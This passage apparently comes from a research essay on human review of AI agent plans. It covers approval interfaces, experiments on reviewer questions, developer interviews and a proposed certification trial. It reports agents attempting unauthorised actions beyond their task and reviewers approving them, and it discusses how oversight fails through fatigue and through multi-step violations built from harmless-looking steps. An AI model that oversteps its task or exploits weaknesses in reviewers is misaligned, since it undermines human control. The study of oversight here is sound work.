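In the first part, a reader who had no role in the decision sees only this record. An examiner describes a change to the task. The reader predicts whether the choice would stay the same and points to the part of the record that supports the prediction. In the second part, the examiner gives the same AI model the task twice, once in its original form and once with the change, without showing it the record either time. The examiner then compares the model's choices with the prediction.

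Lumbroso's example is a choice between ways of keeping users logged in to a phone app. The agent recommends short-lived digital passes that the app renews automatically. According to the record, a central list of sessions would be better if the company needed to be able to cut off a user at the very next request. A reader should therefore predict that the agent will switch to the central list if the security team now requires this, but not if the app's colours have changed. The colour question is a control, because an agent that changes its choice when the colours change is either unstable or relying on a reason missing from the record.

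In a slightly harder case, the reader must predict the answer instead of looking it up. Suppose the company adds a website alongside the phone app. The falsifier doesn't cover this, but one stated reason was that renewable passes suit phone apps. The reader has to apply that reason to the website and conclude that the choice is open again.

The test scores the record, and Lumbroso has not yet run it, but an examiner could adapt it to score a reviewer. The examiner could tell the grid engineer that tomorrow's wind forecast has halved, ask whether the planner would still split the third substation, and then run the planner on both forecasts. Unlike most prediction questions, this one doesn't require the examiner to know the answer beforehand or be an expert on the grid.

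Marking a reviewer's answers against the planner's choices shows whether she can predict those choices, but not whether she can tell if they are good. Suppose the examiner asks what would change if a maintenance crew were working near the substation. The reviewer says nothing would, because she thinks the crew is irrelevant, and the planner changes nothing because it does not account for the danger either. She gets full marks even though both are wrong. The examiner should therefore use the planner to mark questions about why it chose something, and a simulator or independent expert to mark questions about what the plan will do.

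Lumbroso also audited ten falsifiers written in live use and found that all ten stated how hard the decision would be to reverse but not what would trigger a reversal. The sample is small and comes from one person's projects, but it suggests that a quick check for a trigger would be useful before a plan reaches a reviewer. Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans is hard to follow when the explanation is fluent. A missing trigger is easier to spot than a bad explanation, and the planner can be asked to supply it.

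### Questions without a pass mark

Asking questions might help even if nobody marks the answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 214 people. Each person worked through five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a meeting. For each task, they saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

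One group of participants had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then gave written feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

People who considered assumptions gave accurate feedback more often than people who considered what-if questions, and accepted flawed work less often. But neither group differed clearly from people who were given no questions. The finding is stronger evidence for asking about assumptions instead of what-ifs than for asking questions at all.

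The comparison between the two kinds of question is not quite fair either. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote assumption questions for each step, whereas the what-if questions came from a fixed template. The assumption questions may have done better because they were more specific. The what-if questions also had no right answer, so a participant could write anything plausible. Their poor results are therefore weak evidence against prediction questions that an examiner marks.

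A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite: the assumption questions cut the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times the odds with no questions. But this analysis reverses the raw order of all four groups. It also shows people being more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show them being less accurate. The simplest explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate answers as accurate ones. If so, the assumption questions roughly doubled the odds of accurate feedback, since 1/0.45 is about 2.2. Unless Ghosh and colleagues confirm this, the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

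Participants were poor judges of which questions helped them. They rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, although it did not clearly improve accuracy. An organisation that chose its tests by asking reviewers which ones they found useful could easily choose ones that do not improve accuracy.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest a more modest benefit. Five of them went straight to the draft and paid little attention to the plan. Both kinds of question made people look at steps they had skipped and go back to the source material. This helps when people haven't read a plan, which is a different problem from not understanding it.

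### Showing people more about what they approve

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest to testing how people approve an AI plan, because participants decided before the agent acted. The 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six on requests they should have approved and six on requests they should have refused. The first interface gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

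| Interface | Comprehension | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and log added | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

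Comprehension rose at each step and unsafe approvals fell. Between the first interface and the fourth, refusals rose from 64 to 108 out of 240, and 37 of the 44 extra refusals were of unsafe requests. If people had just refused more requests at random, only about 17 of the 44 would have been of unsafe requests, so a general rise in refusals can't explain the fall in unsafe approvals.

The benefit of arranging the facts is much less certain than the benefit of showing them. The estimated differences between the two most detailed interfaces in unsafe approvals and in comprehension (about five points) could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is that people decided about five seconds faster with the arranged version. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. Those requests are the most similar to a switching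 sequence in which each step is harmless alone.

Even a small loss of legitimate approvals could outweigh the safety benefit when unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than an office would normally see. If only ten requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the experiment, moving from the first interface to the fourth would prevent about three unsafe approvals, but reviewers would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests. That trade is worthwhile if an unsafe approval could black out a city, but not if it would only send a slightly embarrassing email. Reviewers might also miss a larger share of unsafe requests when these are rare, because they get used to approving.

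The volunteers' confidence became more accurate as they saw more. Hossain and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people are and whether they are right. Lower is better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. The volunteers scored 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the arranged facts. But in a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's record faster also raised their false confidence.

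### What a pass mark might have changed

Hossain and colleagues measured whether volunteers understood the requests, but counted approvals even from those who did not. The volunteers came from social media communities, and the researchers did not vary their qualifications. The experiment shows that people who see more evidence make better decisions, but it did not test the effect of cancelling approvals after wrong answers.

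The published figures put rough limits on how many unsafe approvals a pass mark would have cancelled. They are consistent with one marked answer per decision, in which case people using the fourth interface gave 44 wrong answers in 240 decisions and approved 29 unsafe requests. If every unsafe approval came with a wrong answer, a pass mark would have cancelled all 29. If wrong answers were unrelated to approvals, it would have cancelled about five, along with about 19 of the 103 legitimate approvals. This range is so wide that the average comprehension score barely helps predict a pass mark's effect.

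The researchers could narrow the range without recruiting anyone, just by counting how often an unsafe approval came with a wrong answer about the same request. This would estimate how many unsafe approvals a pass mark would cancel. It wouldn't show whether people read more carefully when they know that their approval depends on their answers.

An examiner could also get questions without relying on the planner, by using the software behind the fourth interface. The software records what the agent actually does and which files the agent builds from which others, without using the agent's own account. An examiner could use this record to ask where an attachment came from. In a separate trial without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed or could not classify the other 13, and it did worse when parts of the record were missing, so the examiner's questions would omit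 some of the dangers a reviewer most needs to know about.

The same software can also block violations, just as a grid simulator can check a plan directly. When Hossain and colleagues used it this way, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to six in 120 runs with one agent and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

### Grandmasters and ideas from a chess program

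None of these tasks involved ideas that were new to human experts, but chess offers a rare example of one that did. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked inside the program for concepts that seemed to be missing from human play and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

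The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions and chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The grandmaster title is a demanding certificate, yet its holders still improved on these positions after studying the particular ideas involved. This suggests that top experts can learn at least some machine ideas that are new to them, which is encouraging for reviewers. It is also a reason to check whether reviewers have learned the ideas in question.

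The evidence is thin, though. There were only four players, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, so some of the gain could have come from warming up or from easier positions. The researchers also selected only concepts that another program could learn from examples, which left out ideas that might be impossible to teach. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choice. That is reasonable in chess, where the program has proved its strength by winning, but an AI system that plans switching sequences may have no such record. A grandmaster who had learned to imitate the program would also score well, even without being able to tell when it was wrong.

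### What developers do when nobody tests them

Interviews give a better idea of how people treat plans at work than experiments that ask them to judge a plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers, 16 of whom used agents several times a week. Many of the developers put a lot of effort into a plan before the agent started. They went through it with the agent, asked it to explain its approach, and broke large tasks into small ones.

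Afterwards, however, several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading thousands of lines of code, but it shows only what the agent meant to do. A developer could pass a hard test on the plan and still be wrong about the code. The remedy is to compare the plan with a record of the agent's actions. This resembles the rule that an approval should lapse when a plan changes.

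Some developers checked less when the work was unfamiliar. One said that with a software library he had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but he admitted that he wasn't qualified to judge Go. This counts against the proposal to certify people who will refuse whatever they don't understand, because these developers were mostly experienced professionals, and they tended to defer to the agent when the work went beyond what they knew.

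Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Developers also cared less about prototypes than about code that would join a large existing system. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the sample is too small to show how common these habits are.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests, in which an agent asks whether it may run a command or change a file. People considered how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. They were reluctant to allow destructive commands or access to sensitive data. But how closely they looked also depended on their general trust in the agent and how much time they had. It would therefore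 be unfair to conclude that developers approve everything an agent asks for.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what someone wants, since they may only reflect fatigue. Similarly, a long run of approvals on a reviewer's record can look like experience, but it could equally come from someone who stopped reading months ago.

An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, shows how little required approval can achieve. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved actions one at a time, some left that to an AI model, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The advance rules stopped fewer of the actions that went beyond the agent's task than either kind of case-by-case review did. Even so, a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

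### A trial with four groups

Hossain, Ghosh, Wu and their colleagues did not require a correct answer before approval or compare certified reviewers with uncertified ones. Their experiments therefore can't measure U_c − U_ct, the rise in unsafe approvals from dropping the test. The most informative trial would have four groups, all reviewing the same plans.

| | An approval counts at once | An approval counts only after a pass |
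|---|---|---|
| Certified reviewers | U_c | U_ct |
| Uncertified reviewers | U_n | U_nt |

The two certified groups are enough to show whether certification can replace the test. The uncertified groups would show how much certification helps and whether the test could replace it. They would also show whether the test helps certified reviewers less than uncertified ones because certified reviewers already understand most plans.

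Researchers would assign people at random to the tested or untested group. They shouldn't have the same person do both, because someone who has faced a few tests will probably read later plans more carefully even when no test is coming. They can't hand out certificates at random, and certified people will also be older and more experienced, so simply comparing them with uncertified people wouldn't isolate the effect of certification. One solution is to recruit trainees, choose at random which half starts the course first, and run the trial when that half has qualified. If the course were as long as a reactor operator's, reaching that point would take a year and a half.

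The plans should include all three degrees of novelty. New instances and new combinations are easy to produce with grid software. For unfamiliar principles, the researchers could invent a device, add it to the simulator and have the planner use it. No reviewer would have seen the device before, but the researchers would know exactly how it behaves, so they could write the trial's answer key. An invented device may be easier to understand than something an advanced AI system comes up with.

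The people who write the test questions must not know which plans are unsafe. If they did, they would ask about the flaw, and the test would look far more effective than it could be in practice. They should get the same plan and background information that an examiner would get at work, and a fixed amount of time to choose their questions.

The researchers should also record each reviewer's decision before marking the test. In a hypothetical example, each certified group reviews 200 unsafe plans and 200 sound ones.

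| Certified reviewers | Unsafe plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 60 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Test, before the marking | 44 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| Test, after failures cancel approvals | 20 of 200 | 152 of 200 |

Here the test prevents 40 unsafe approvals. People who expect a test decide more carefully, which prevents 16, and failed tests cancel the other 24. Cancelling approvals at random until only 20 unsafe ones remained would have cut sound approvals from 180 to 60, so the test is clearly more useful than random cancellation. If nearly all the benefit had come from reviewers expecting a test, an organisation could save money by testing a random sample of plans without telling reviewers which ones.

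The size of the trial depends heavily on which answer turns out to be true. Because one reviewer's decisions are not independent, the usual correction multiplies the required number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same reviewer. With ten unsafe plans each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. To detect a fall in unsafe approvals from 30% to 15%, with an 80% chance of success, researchers would need about 120 independent decisions in each group. After the correction that is about 230, or 23 reviewers. To show that dropping the test raises a rate near 25% by no more than five points, they would need the 1,200 decisions calculated earlier. After the correction that is about 2,280, or 228 certified reviewers in each group.

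A single grid company could therefore run a study capable of showing that a plan-specific test helps a lot, but a study capable of showing that certificates are enough would need about ten times as many people. Each reviewer would also need nearly seven hours to judge ten unsafe plans if half of the plans were unsafe and each took 20 minutes. If one plan in ten were unsafe, which is still far more than anyone would hope to see at work, the same reviewer would need more than 33 hours.
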